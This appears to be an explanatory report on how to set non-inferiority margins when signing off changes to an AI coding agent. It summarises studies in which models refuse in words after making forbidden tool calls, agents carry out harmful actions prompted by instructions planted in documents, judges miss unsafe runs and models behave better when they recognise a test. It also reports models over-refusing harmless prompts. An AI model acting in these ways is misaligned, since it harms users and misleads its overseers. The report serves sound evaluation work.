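A modified scaffold put the answer options back into every worker's prompt. On 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under ordinary map-reduce and 186 with the options restored, which recovered 91% of the loss. The recovery was 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama 4. The modified prompt also told the workers to consider the options, so these figures do not cleanly separate a measurement problem from a real decline in safety.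 Still, the missing options seem to have caused much of the drop for several models.

The form of a question can change a safety score by far more than a typical margin. In another experiment, five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. They resisted sycophancy in 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of open-ended ones. GPT-5.2 did best on the multiple-choice questions and Opus 4.6 on the open-ended ones. Some of the gap between the two forms may come from grading, because a program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key while an AI judge graded the open-ended ones.

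A fair comparison gives both configurations the same tasks in the same form, and that form should match real use. For the coding assistant, the test should give each configuration a repository and a database it could damage, then check what it did to them. Multiple-choice questions about database safety would be a poor substitute.

Losing information between agents can also cause real harm. A scaffold that drops answer options might equally drop a user's instruction to leave the live database alone. Gringras recommends that audits trace how many safety-critical instructions reach the agents that do the work.

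The study measures only proxies for harms such as destroyed data, and it has other limits as a guide to agent safety. Its scaffolds were simple: ReAct had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt, and the model called a tool in about a quarter of ReAct runs. The models date from February 2026. Opus 4.6 was also the main model used to build the test software, although map-reduce still lowered safety by 5.6 percentage points when Gringras left Opus out. The results are stronger evidence that averages can mislead than of how any particular product will behave.

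### Refusing in words and acting anyway

The coding assistant causes harm through its tools, so a measure of what it writes could miss the harm entirely. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether models that refuse a request in writing also refrain from carrying it out. They gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals, law and computer infrastructure, and made requests that the rules of each field forbade. Each scenario ran under three system prompts: one neutral, one that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use. They analysed 17,420 runs, including 3,887 controls with legitimate requests.

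A program checked every tool call against fixed rules, and a separate check looked for a refusal in the model's final message. All six models sometimes refused in writing after making the forbidden call. Even with the safety prompt, this happened in 219 runs, about 5% of those with forbidden requests. With the prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in writing 266 times and had made a forbidden call in 211 of those runs (79%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made a forbidden call in 7% of the runs where it refused in writing.

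Because the refusal came after the tool calls, some models may have looked up the data and then declined to share it. Refusing at that point limits the damage when the tool only reads records, but it would not help if the tool had already deleted them.

The same experiment shows how much the prompt alone can change a model's actions. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs with the safety prompt, 31% with the neutral prompt and 16% with the prompt that encouraged tool use. A developer that exempted prompt changes from testing could miss a shift of that size.

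Cartagena and Teixeira also tried a safeguard that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' output. With the neutral prompt, it reduced leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 pp, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, although the experiment could have missed a change smaller than roughly 10 pp. Sign-off should depend on completed harms, because those are what users suffer. Attempts are worth counting separately, because they indicate what would happen if someone later weakened the safeguard.

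Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a related gap between judging an action and choosing it in *Says Block, Still Acts*. They gave three open-weight models two versions of the same workplace scenarios. In one, the model judged whether an action should be allowed or blocked, and in the other it chose its next action from a list of tool calls. The main test used 60 scenarios in which the action was possible but against policy. Qwen3-32B correctly judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it in 16 scenarios, Mistral-Small-3.2 in 35 and Gemma3-27B in all 60. The researchers calculated these preferences from the probabilities the models gave to each action, and no model carried out any action.

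They then altered the models' internal activity to test whether the judgement controlled the choice of action. Pushing a model's internal verdict towards "block" changed its preferred action only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as altering the activity to target the action itself. But writing a "block" verdict into the prompt strongly affected the choice. A scaffold that gives the acting agent an explicit verdict might therefore make that agent safer, but a candidate that only answers safety questions better has not been shown to act more safely.

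### Counting harmful actions in different scaffolds

In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted completed harmful actions. They built 120 scenarios in sealed copies of workplaces, such as a software team and a law office, and placed hostile instructions in material the agent would read during ordinary work. They ran each scenario three times and took the majority result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the harmful action in 40.0% of scenarios under the OpenClaw agent framework, 45.8% under NemoClaw and 48.6% under Nanobot. The kind of material in which attacks succeeded most often also differed between frameworks.

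These figures have no confidence intervals. Even if all 120 scenarios ran in each framework, the 95% interval for the 8.6 pp difference between OpenClaw and Nanobot, calculated as if the results were separate samples, would be about −4 to +21 pp. The scaffold may have made the agent much more vulnerable or made no difference. The study is a reason to test each scaffold on real actions, but it does not establish the size of the effect.

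The results by type of harm are a stronger reason to measure harms separately. In OpenClaw, Sonnet 4.6 leaked data in 65% of the scenarios designed to cause a leak, but it never forwarded credentials or took a destructive action. If a new scaffold led it to destroy data occasionally while leaking a little less, the overall rate could stay at 40%. A separate count of destructive actions would show the change if the test included enough opportunities for them.

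### Looking safer by doing less

An agent that stops working usually does less harm. In the experiment by Cartagena and Teixeira, DeepSeek V3.2 avoided forbidden calls in 21% of runs with the neutral prompt and in 50% with the prompt that encouraged it to use tools. Most of this improvement came from inactivity, as the share of runs in which it used no tools rose from 7% to 35%. Among runs with at least one tool call, the share without a forbidden call rose only from 14% to 22%.

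Differences between models can have the same cause. With the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models, but it used no tools in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%. Using no tools can be the right response to a forbidden request, so Claude's result still has some value, but a coding assistant that also uses no tools on ordinary requests is of little use.

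A developer can guard against this by measuring how often the agent refuses legitimate tasks or leaves them unfinished. This second measure needs its own margin and set of tasks, because a score that combines refusals of harmless and dangerous requests is hard to interpret. Gringras used a refusal benchmark with 375 harmless prompts and 125 dangerous ones. A model that never refused would score 75.0%, slightly more than the six models' average of 74.5% when they answered directly.

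Map-reduce raised the score on this benchmark, but it made one model more useful and another less safe. GPT-5.2 refused 37.1% of harmless prompts, down from 57.1%, while Llama 4 refused 83.2% of dangerous prompts, down from 94.4%. Because the benchmark has three harmless prompts for every dangerous one, the combined score can rise even when a model becomes more willing to help with dangerous requests. Measuring refusals of harmless and dangerous prompts separately would detect both changes.

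### Why insensitive tests favour approval

A test with poor assay sensitivity can pass a candidate that is really worse, and an unreliable grader is one cause. Suppose the grader detects a share $s$ of the runs in which real harm occurs and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless runs. If the true harm rate is $p$, the measured rate is $sp + f(1-p)$. The measured difference between the two configurations is then

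$$(s-f)(p_{new}-p_{old})$$

A grader that detects half of all harms and raises no false alarms turns a true rise of 0.8 pp into a measured rise of 0.4 pp. With a margin of 0.5 pp and enough tasks, the candidate passes. Running more tasks makes this mistake more likely, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

AI judges can miss much of the harm that human experts find. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 356 tasks with real tools in a sealed environment. Human experts reviewed a sample of 100 runs by GPT-4o and rated 71.7% of them unsafe, while GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, rated only 35.9% unsafe, so it caught at most about half of the unsafe runs. It often missed cases where the agent used its tools to carry out an unsafe request without ever agreeing to it in words. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and newer judges may do better, but a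 developer should measure its own judge's accuracy before relying on it.

Programs that inspect the final state of files and websites can catch some of what a judge misses. In 6% to 15% of tasks, depending on the model, the judge called a run safe although such a program had found damage. The programs cannot detect a failed attempt that leaves no trace, so using both kinds of grader is safer than relying on either one.

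The formula assumes that the grader works equally well on both configurations. A multi-agent scaffold produces longer records, divided among several agents, which may make harm harder for a grader to spot. Suppose the true harm rate rises from 2% to 3%, while the share of harms the grader detects falls from 80% to 50%. The measured rate falls from 1.6% to 1.5%, so the candidate appears to be an improvement even though it causes harm 50% more often.

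Tasks that end before the agent encounters any danger also reduce sensitivity, because each adds a harmless result to both versions. In *OpenAgentSafety*, the judge classified 35% to 49% of tasks this way, often because the agent could not log in or navigate a website. Those estimates are probably too high, since the judge's figure was 42.4% in the sample that human experts reviewed, while the experts' figure was 20.7%. If 40% of tasks end early, a true rise of 0.8 pp in the remaining tasks appears as 0.48 pp overall, just inside the invented assistant's margin.

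Leaving out the unfinished tasks would create a different problem. A better scaffold might complete the login that the old one couldn't, and then reach the dangerous part of the task more often. Users would experience any extra harm that resulted, so the developer should base the main comparison on all tasks and report separately how many reached a point of danger.

A benchmark can also become too easy, or saturated. In open-ended form, every model Gringras tested scored at least 97.5% on BBQ, and two scored 100%. Questions that almost every version gets right are little help in predicting which version would fail on harder ones. Short tests may also miss failures. In a sample of eight financial scenarios, Wei and colleagues found that attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 77.5% of the time in 64-turn conversations, but only 50.0% in 10-turn ones.

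Gringras cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for evidence that leading models increasingly distinguish evaluations from real use. If both configurations behave unusually well during a test, the comparison will miss differences that appear only after release. A candidate could even look safer because its new tools or prompt help it detect the test.

### Checking the test with a weakened configuration

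A developer can check a test's sensitivity by also testing a third configuration that is deliberately worse. For the coding assistant, this could be the current version without the step where a person approves database changes, run in a sealed environment so that it cannot do real damage. If this version passes, the test cannot detect the kind of harm that the approval step prevents, and a pass for the real candidate is very little evidence that it is safe.

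The developer needs independent evidence that the weakened version is worse. A prompt that encourages tool use may not weaken every model. In the experiment by Cartagena and Teixeira, it increased forbidden calls in five of the six models but reduced them in DeepSeek. Removing a safeguard is likely to be more reliable than changing a prompt, but people should still review a sample of the results to confirm that harm has increased.

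The weakness should also be modest. If the weakened assistant causes harm in 12% of tasks, detecting it says little about whether the test would notice a rise from 2% to 3%. The developer can create a smaller difference by using the weakened version for a random 10% of tasks and the current version for the rest. The expected harm rate is then

$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 12\% = 3\%$$

This is 1 pp above the current rate, which is twice the margin, so a test suitable for sign-off should very rarely pass the mixture. Each serious harm needs its own version of this check, because removing the approval step for database changes does not show whether the test can detect leaked passwords.

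The developer should check the grader separately. It can do this by running the grader on records of runs that people have already classified as harmful or harmless, with the labels hidden. The results give estimates of $s$ and $f$. The sample should include records from both the reference and the candidate, because the grader may make errors at different rates on the two. People should also review some runs from the real test that the grader marked safe, since any harms it missed will be among those runs.

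Reading the raw records can expose mistakes that no summary statistic would reveal. In a side experiment, Gringras found an apparent gap of 48 percentage points between two agent frameworks. The scoring program had counted the pronoun "I" as a multiple-choice answer, and fixing the error reduced the gap to 15 points. Using a simple program that looked for refusal phrases instead of an AI judge would also have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

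Because the current configuration already has users, its harm rate in tests can also be compared with its harm rate in real use. Suppose reviewers find harm in 2% of hazard-prone tasks in a sample of real sessions, but the same configuration causes harm in only 0.2% of test tasks. The test tasks may be too easy, the grader may be missing harm, or the agent may be behaving better because it recognises the test. Building test tasks from real sessions, with private information removed, would make them more representative and probably harder to recognise.

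The developer should set the required results for these checks before the test. If the weakened configuration passes or the grader misses too many known harms, the comparison is invalid, even if the candidate does well. The developer must then fix the test and rerun both configurations.

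## Turning a risk tolerance into a margin

The coding assistant's margin has so far been 0.5 percentage points (pp) for all harmful actions together, because its developer was prepared to risk 500 more of them a month. The developer could instead require the new configuration to keep most of the protection that the current safeguards provide, or work out how much worse the new configuration would have to be before the change was not worth releasing. These methods can give very different margins, and a developer that tries several should normally adopt the smallest. All of them depend on a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, but they put that judgement into a form that other people can challenge.

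### A budget for additional harm

The simplest derivation starts with a count. If the developer will tolerate at most $B$ additional harmful actions a month, and the assistant handles $N$ hazard-prone tasks a month, the margin is

$$\Delta = \frac{B}{N} = \frac{500}{100{,}000} = 0.5\text{ pp}$$

The budget itself must be justified. For example, the developer's support staff might be able to restore about 500 more lost files a month without keeping any customer waiting more than a day. Someone who thinks the margin is too generous can then question that figure, which is easier than arguing about half a percentage point in the abstract. In its draft guideline, the European Medicines Agency similarly gives "an acceptable increase in risk" as an example of a proper basis for a drug safety margin.

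A budget based on restoring files does not make sense for harms that nobody can undo, so the developer has to weight harms by severity. Suppose its customers consider one deleted database as bad as 50 overwritten files. A budget of 500 file-equivalents would then allow 300 more overwritten files and four more deleted databases, since $300 + 4 \times 50 = 500$.

| Harm | Current number a month | Tolerated increase | Margin |
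|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten file | 1,900 | 300 | 0.3 pp |
| Deleted database | 100 | 4 | 0.004 pp |

The candidate must pass on both measures. If the true increase were 500 file-equivalents or more, at least one of the two harms must have risen by at least its full margin, so the chance of passing both tests would be at most about 2.5%.

The developer could instead add up the weighted harms and test the total. That would catch the scaffold from the previous section that overwrote 400 fewer files but deleted 200 more databases, because the total would rise by 9,600 file-equivalents. The scaffold would come out worse than the reference at any weight above two files per database. But a weighted total would also let a candidate offset ten more deleted databases a month by overwriting 500 fewer files, which separate margins would prevent.

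A margin of 0.004 pp allows one additional deletion in 25,000 tasks, and a test with a few thousand tasks cannot confirm that the increase is that small. The developer should find another way to prevent deletions, such as requiring a person to approve them. Widening the margin until the test is feasible would not make the additional deletions any more acceptable.

The developer also has to allow for the grader's mistakes. If the grader detects 80% of harms and raises no false alarms, a true rise of 0.5 pp appears as 0.4 pp, so the margin for the measured rates should be 0.4 pp. If the developer kept it at 0.5 pp, a candidate could pass with a true rise of up to 0.625 pp, or 625 more harmful actions a month.

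### Preserving the effect of the safeguards

Drug regulators often derive a margin from the established drug's benefit. The FDA distinguishes two quantities. M1 is the whole effect, compared with a placebo, that the established drug is assumed to have in the new trial. M2 is the largest loss of that effect that would be clinically acceptable. M2 can never be larger than M1, because a drug that lost the whole effect would be no better than a placebo.

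M1 comes from data. The FDA usually takes the cautious end of the 95% confidence interval from earlier placebo trials, which was 2.1 pp in the streptokinase example. M2 is a matter of judgement, and in that example it was half of M1. The FDA is stricter about M1 when a trial narrowly fails, because a trial that cannot rule out a loss of M1 gives no assurance that the new drug works at all. A trial that narrowly misses M2 may still be acceptable, for example if it was meant to rule out a loss of 50% of the effect and ruled out only a loss of 52%.

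According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, one of drug companies' main complaints about the 2010 draft was that it defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", and the final version gave no new definition. By convention, though, trials of heart drugs usually require the new drug to keep half of the existing drug's effect. Antibiotics tend to have much larger effects, and their trials commonly use margins of 10 to 15 percentage points.

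An AI developer could borrow this method by treating the model without its safeguards as the placebo. Suppose the developer runs the coding assistant in a sealed environment with its safeguards removed, and it does harm in 12% of tasks. With the safeguards the rate is 2%, so they remove 10 pp. If $p_{none}$ is the rate without safeguards and $f$ is the share of their effect that the candidate must keep, the margin is

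$$\Delta = (1-f)(p_{none} - p_{old})$$

Keeping 95% of the effect allows a loss of 0.5 pp, the same as the harm budget. Keeping 50%, as in trials of heart drugs, allows 5 pp. The harm rate could then rise from 2% to almost 7%, adding nearly 5,000 harmful actions a month.

Rearranging the formula shows what these percentages mean in practice. The candidate's harm rate must satisfy

$$p_{new} < f\,p_{old} + (1-f)\,p_{none}$$

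The right-hand side is the harm rate of a product that runs with its safeguards switched off in a share $1-f$ of tasks. A developer that requires the changed product to keep 95% of the safeguards' effect will accept almost as much harm as if the safeguards failed in one task out of 20, and one that requires only 50% will accept almost as much as if they failed in half of tasks.

The estimate of 10 pp is uncertain. With 3,000 tasks in each condition, the 95% interval would run from about 8.7 to 11.3 pp. Following the FDA's practice, the developer would set M1 at the lower bound, 8.7 pp. Preserving 95% of that effect leaves a margin of about 0.44 pp.

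Calculating M1 can reveal a problem that a harm budget would miss. Suppose the safeguards reduce a particular harm only from 2.3% to 2%. M1 is then at most 0.3 pp, and a candidate with no safeguards could pass a test with a margin of 0.5 pp. The developer might be willing to accept 300 more of these harms a month, but it could not present the pass as evidence that the candidate's safeguards work.

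### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Most non-inferiority trials cannot include a placebo group, so researchers have to assume that the established drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. Statisticians call this the constancy assumption, and it can fail as medical care improves or different patients enter the trials. A similar assumption about AI safeguards would be risky, because a filter that stopped last year's jailbreaks may not stop this year's. But unlike most drug companies, an AI developer can avoid the assumption if it can safely run the unprotected model alongside the reference and the candidate. The European Medicines Agency calls the equivalent drug trial, with a placebo group as well as both drugs, ideal from a scientific perspective.

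The analogy is weaker when it comes to defining the placebo. A dummy pill is easy to specify, but "a model without safeguards" could mean a model with no output filter, no safety instructions in its prompt or no safety training. The more protection the developer removes, the more harm the unprotected model does and the larger the margin becomes, so a developer with a more dangerous underlying model is allowed more additional harm. If a model with more of its protection removed did harm in 42% of tasks, the safeguards would be preventing 40 pp of that harm, and a rule that the candidate must keep 95% of the effect would allow a loss of 2 pp, or 2,000 more harmful actions a month.

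The European Medicines Agency raises the same objection in medicine. In its draft replacement for a 2005 guideline on choosing margins, the agency accepts preserving a share of the established drug's effect as a statistical safeguard for showing that a new drug works at all. Preserving that share does not by itself justify the loss clinically. The agency points out that even when the established drug has a large effect, losing a large part of it may not be acceptable.

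The convention of keeping half also exists partly because trials are expensive. The FDA explains that a stricter requirement would usually make large heart trials infeasible, even where it might be clinically reasonable. The agency asks for more than half when a drug's effect is large enough for a trial of practical size to show that more has been kept. Running more tasks on an AI agent is usually much cheaper than recruiting more patients, so an AI developer has less justification for keeping only half.

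Preserved effect is therefore most useful as an upper limit on a margin that the developer has derived another way. It is especially relevant when the candidate replaces a safeguard. For example, a developer that wants to replace human approval with an automatic filter should know how much harm the approval was preventing and how much of that protection the filter keeps.

### The smallest worsening that would change the decision

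Another approach is to ask how much worse the candidate would have to be before the developer decided not to release it. Suppose the new scaffold would save customers work worth $100,000 a month, and a typical harmful action costs them $200 to put right. With $V$ for the monthly benefit and $c$ for the cost of one harmful action, the benefit disappears when the harm rate rises by

$$\Delta = \frac{V}{cN} = \frac{100{,}000}{200 \times 100{,}000} = 0.5\text{ pp}$$

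At that point the extra harm costs customers as much as the scaffold saves them. A scaffold worth only $20,000 a month would justify a margin of 0.1 pp at most. If the harm were a deleted database costing $20,000, even the more valuable scaffold could justify only five more deletions a month, a margin of 0.005 pp.

This calculation is easy to abuse, because the developer has an incentive to overestimate the benefit. The FDA allows a wider margin for a drug that has an important advantage over existing treatments, such as fewer serious side effects. The European Medicines Agency does not accept assumed advantages as an argument for a wider margin when researchers plan a trial, and advises them to demonstrate the advantages separately. An AI developer could similarly set the margin on harm without counting the expected benefit, and then require separate evidence of that benefit, for instance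 that the candidate's task completion rate is at least 5 pp higher than the reference's. The break-even figure would still be useful as a ceiling, since a margin above it could allow a change that leaves customers worse off.

Gringras gives a reason of this type for the 2 pp margin in his study of scaffolds: it is the smallest difference he thinks could plausibly affect a deployment decision. This is the right sort of reason because it refers to something a developer would do differently, but he doesn't identify a particular decision or give evidence of how developers make them. For the coding assistant, 2 pp would mean 2,000 more harmful actions a month, double the current number, and it is hard to believe that a developer would ignore a smaller increase.

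He also notes that 2 pp is smaller than the gap between the best and worst models on any of his benchmarks. This is a weaker argument, since a wide gap may only mean that some models on the market are unsafe. He names 1, 3 and 5 pp as alternative margins for checking his conclusions. The two scaffolds that were equivalent to direct use within 2 pp would not have been equivalent within 1 pp, because their 90% intervals extended to losses of 1.19 and 1.37 pp.

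Gringras recommends reporting the number needed to harm, which could help developers judge whether a margin is reasonable. This is the number of tasks that lead, on average, to one additional harmful result, and it equals 1 divided by the difference in rates. A margin of 2 pp allows almost one additional harm in every 50 tasks, and a margin of 0.5 pp almost one in every 200. Many people will find it easier to decide whether those figures are acceptable than to judge a percentage.

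### Margins that do not measure tolerance

Other AI researchers have chosen margins for reasons that suit their own studies but would not suit safety sign-off. In *Illusion*, Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026) added fake messages between agents in a multi-agent system to hide which ones communicate with each other. They wanted to show that this did not substantially change the system's answers or make them less accurate, and they used a margin of 0.05 for both comparisons (5 percentage points for accuracy).

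They chose the 0.05 margin by comparing runs of the original system with each other to measure how much the results varied when nothing had changed. The 90% intervals for their measure of output similarity reached as far as 0.040 from zero, and the 95% intervals for accuracy extended up to 3.2 pp either side of the estimate. The margin is larger than both, so an unchanged system would have a reasonable chance of passing. During development they ran 30 tasks instead of 100, which made the intervals about 1.8 times as wide, and they doubled the margin to 0.10.

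Cheung and colleagues fixed the margin before the test, and 2 of their 18 accuracy comparisons failed. But the noise floor depends on the size of the test and doesn't show how much loss is tolerable. A safety team that used the same reasoning could widen its margin by running fewer tasks. With 200 tasks per version and a harm rate of 2%, the noise in the coding assistant's results would be about 2.7 pp in either direction. A margin of 3 pp would exceed that noise and permit almost 3,000 more harmful actions a month.

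The European Medicines Agency warns against this. If a trial of feasible size cannot rule out a relevant loss, the agency considers it bad practice to define "an arbitrary achievable margin" and wants researchers to acknowledge that they cannot meet the expected standard. Measuring the noise floor is still worthwhile if the developer uses it to decide how many tasks to run. The test is too small if two sets of runs of the same configuration cannot pass against the chosen margin.

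Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, took their margin from a claim they were auditing. They studied LatentMAS, a system in which one AI agent passes its internal working memory to the next instead of writing a message. Its developers had reported an average gain of 2.8% over a text-based version across nine benchmarks and credited it to the memory's content. Cheng and colleagues gave the receiving agent the memory from a different question and measured how much accuracy changed. They set an equivalence margin of ±2.8 percentage points, so a pass would show that having the right memory contributed less than the full claimed gain.

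They fixed the margin before they saw any results. They did not base it on the gains reported for individual tasks because those gains had no uncertainty estimates, and some were negative, so they could not serve as margins. For the models and tasks in the audit, the gains ranged from −1.6 to +2.3 points. They also compared their work with another audit of the same system, which used a stricter margin of ±1 point and could not establish equivalence.

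This margin works like M1 because it equals the entire effect in dispute. It suits the question Cheng and colleagues asked, although a contribution of 2.7 points would pass while accounting for nearly all of the claimed gain. It would not suit safety sign-off, because a system's gain in accuracy doesn't indicate how much additional harm its users could tolerate. A developer that used the same figure for the coding assistant would accept up to 2,800 more harmful actions a month.

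### Absolute and relative margins

The margins so far have been absolute: they limit the difference between two rates. A relative margin limits their ratio. For the coding assistant, whose reference harm rate is 2%, an absolute margin of 0.5 pp and a relative margin of 25% both set the limit at 2.5%. With a different reference harm rate, the same two margins would give very different limits.

| Reference harm rate | Limit with a 0.5 pp margin | Limit with a 25% margin |
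|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.5% (500 more a month) | 25% (5,000 more a month) |
| 2% | 2.5% (500 more a month) | 2.5% (500 more a month) |
| 0.1% | 0.6% (500 more a month) | 0.125% (25 more a month) |

An absolute margin is too lenient for rare harms. For example, a margin of 0.5 pp would allow database deletions to increase almost sixfold. Gringras acknowledges a similar problem with his own margin, which means something different when 98% of answers are safe than when 70% are. A loss of 2 pp doubles the number of unsafe answers at 98% and increases it by about 7% at 70%.

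The FDA encountered this problem with drugs that dissolve clots. As care for heart attacks improved, fewer patients died even without the drugs, so the number of lives a drug could save shrank too. A fixed margin of about 1 pp would eventually have allowed a new drug to lose most of the benefit. For a later drug, tenecteplase, the FDA therefore used a ratio. Earlier trials indicated that the established drug, alteplase, cut the risk of death to at most 0.78 of the risk with a placebo, a reduction of at least 0.22. Keeping half of that reduction meant that the risk with tenecteplase could be at most 0.89 of the placebo risk. The largest acceptable ratio between the two drugs was therefore

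$$\frac{0.89}{0.78} \approx 1.14$$

The upper limit in the trial was 1.104, and the FDA approved the drug.

AI developers may face the same situation as models improve. If a better model cuts the assistant's harm rate to 0.4%, the old margin of 0.5 pp would allow the next scaffold to more than double that rate, to 0.9%. A relative margin of 25% would shrink with the rate and allow a rise only to 0.5%.

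Ratios can also help when test tasks are more dangerous than real ones. Suppose the reference does harm in 8% of test tasks but only 2% of real tasks. If the new scaffold multiplies the harm rate by the same factor in both settings, a 25% relative margin means a limit of 10% in the test and 2.5% in real use. Applying the absolute margin of 0.5 pp directly to the test results would be four times too strict. In the FDA's experience, ratios tend to be more stable than differences when rates vary between groups of patients. That experience comes from medicine, so a developer should check whether the factor is similar in both settings by comparing test results with real use for changes it has already released.

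Relative margins have weaknesses of their own. They are very permissive when the reference is already harmful, as the row for 20% shows, and they do not work at all when the reference rate is zero. The developer can avoid both extremes by applying the two limits together:

$$p_{new} < \min(p_{old} + \Delta,\; R\,p_{old})$$

Here $R$ is the largest acceptable ratio, such as 1.25. With that ratio and an absolute margin of 0.5 pp, the relative limit is stricter when the reference rate is below 2%, and the absolute limit is stricter above it. For a harm that the reference cannot cause, the developer still needs a separate limit on the candidate's rate.

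### When the new version attracts more use

Both kinds of margin apply to rates, but a harm budget is a total. Suppose a better scaffold doubles use to 200,000 hazard-prone tasks a month while the harm rate stays at 2%. Harmful actions would rise from 2,000 to 4,000 a month, and the candidate could pass even though the budget allows only 500 additional actions.

To stay within the budget, the developer has to calculate the margin from the expected volume. With $N_{old}$ and $N_{new}$ for the monthly number of tasks before and after the change,

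$$\Delta = \frac{N_{old}\,p_{old} + B}{N_{new}} - p_{old}$$

For the assistant, the total may not exceed 2,500 a month. With 200,000 tasks a month, the rate may not exceed 1.25%, so the margin is −0.75 pp. A negative margin means the candidate must be safer than the reference by at least that amount. Even modest growth in tasks uses up the budget, and the margin is already zero at 125,000 tasks a month.

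Nobody knows at sign-off how many people will use the new version. The developer could base the margin on a high forecast or approve the candidate only up to a certain volume. A margin of 0.27 pp would keep the total within the budget if use grew by no more than 10%, and the developer could review its approval if use grew faster.

It is debatable whether a developer should have to offset growth, because more use also brings more benefit and some of the new tasks may come from more dangerous products. If customers move 100,000 tasks from a rival assistant with a harm rate of 3%, the rival's harmful actions fall by 3,000 while the developer's rise by 2,000, a net fall of 1,000. The case for a fixed total is stronger when the new tasks would not otherwise have involved AI, or when the people harmed do not use the product. The developer should decide whose harm the budget covers before looking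 at the results.

The margin also has to use a unit that the new scaffold cannot inflate, such as customer requests rather than tool calls. Suppose the old scaffold makes 20 tool calls per task and 0.1% of them are harmful, which gives two harmful actions per 100 tasks. The new one makes 60 calls per task, of which 0.05% are harmful, giving three per 100 tasks. The rate per tool call has halved, but customers get 50% more harmful actions for the same amount of work.

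### When to allow no loss

A positive margin is partly an allowance for uncertainty, which is one answer to the objection that no additional harm should be accepted. With 20,000 tasks per configuration and harm rates near 2%, the upper confidence limit lies about 0.27 pp above the measured change in harm rate. With a margin of 0.5 pp, a candidate can therefore pass only if its measured change is below about 0.23 pp, and many candidates that pass will be no worse than the reference.

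A margin of zero would turn the non-inferiority test into a test for improvement. A candidate with the same harm rate as the reference would pass only 2.5% of the time, however many tasks the developer ran. With 20,000 tasks per configuration, its measured harm rate would have to be about 0.27 pp below the reference's to pass. This would block many harmless changes, including ones that fix other problems or make the product more useful.

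Uncertainty justifies testing against a small positive margin, but not releasing a change that offers nothing in return for the added risk. If a new scaffold only saves the developer money, its customers bear the risk of additional harm and get no benefit unless the developer passes on the savings. Bystanders are worse off, since they may be harmed by a product they never chose to use. A positive margin is easiest to justify when the change clearly benefits the people exposed to the risk and the possible harm is minor and easy to repair.

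In other cases the developer should require an improvement, or at least make the margin very small. The FDA generally expects stricter margins when a treatment failure has irreversible results, such as death. This suggests allowing the coding assistant almost no increase in deletions of databases that have no backup. The developer should also require an improvement when the reference already does more harm than the developer considers acceptable, or when growth or earlier changes have used up the harm budget. If an easy precaution would prevent the additional harm, the developer has little reason to accept that harm.

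Railway engineers use a principle that appears to allow no loss of safety, called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". French regulations use a similar term, GAME, for "globally at least equivalent". A 2017 French decree, quoted by STRMTG, the government's technical service for guided transport, applies the principle to new public guided transport systems and to parts of existing ones. Operators must design, build and modify them so that overall safety for users, staff and third parties is at least equivalent to the existing level. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) explains how to demonstrate this for urban guided transport and secondary railways. The principle now extends to automated vehicles, and STRMTG's *GAME Implementation guide for automated road transport systems (ARTS)* sets out a method for them. That guide is not a regulation,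 but following it can count as an indication of compliance.

Like a non-inferiority test, GAMAB uses the existing system as its standard and covers modifications as well as new systems, but it has no stated allowance for a loss of safety. If "at least equivalent" were a statistical rule, it would require either a margin of zero, which an equally safe system would almost always fail to meet, or a small positive margin that is not in the wording. The principle makes more sense as a requirement for the whole safety case, which can draw on engineering analysis as well as accident counts.

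The word "globally" also allows a system to be riskier in one respect if it is safer in others. A developer could apply this to the coding assistant by allowing no increase in the severity-weighted total. If one deleted database counts as 50 overwritten files, a candidate that overwrote 300 more files a month would have to delete at least six fewer databases a month. The developer would still need a separate margin for deleted databases, because otherwise a large enough reduction in overwritten files could offset an increase in deleted databases.

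## Who sets the margin

Every way of deriving a margin starts from someone's judgement about how much harm is acceptable. So far, the developer of the coding assistant has itself decided that 500 more harmful actions a month were tolerable, turned that number into a margin of 0.5 percentage points (pp), run the test and read the result. These steps need different kinds of knowledge and authority, and the same people should not do them all.

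Deciding how much additional harm to tolerate is a value judgement. Statistical skill cannot settle whether a faster assistant is worth 500 more overwritten files a month. Turning that tolerance into a margin is technical work, because it requires dividing by the expected volume and allowing for harms the grader misses. Deciding whether the candidate passed should be close to arithmetic, although someone still has to rule on disputed runs and on whether the test was sensitive enough.

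Merging these decisions can hide the value judgement. Suppose a product manager proposes a margin of 1 pp because a smaller one would take another week of testing. This scheduling choice would also double the tolerated harm, from 500 to 1,000 actions a month. If the developer keeps the decisions separate, someone with authority has to accept those 1,000 actions in writing before anyone can widen the margin.

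### Who gains from a wide margin

Whoever wants the release benefits from a wide margin. Suppose a new scaffold raises the assistant's true harm rate from 2% to 2.4%, and the developer tests 20,000 tasks on each configuration. The scaffold would pass about 10% of the time with a margin of 0.5 pp and 98% of the time with a margin of 1 pp. A team that has spent months on the scaffold could improve its chances far more by arguing for the wider margin than by making the scaffold safer, and its members might sincerely believe their arguments.

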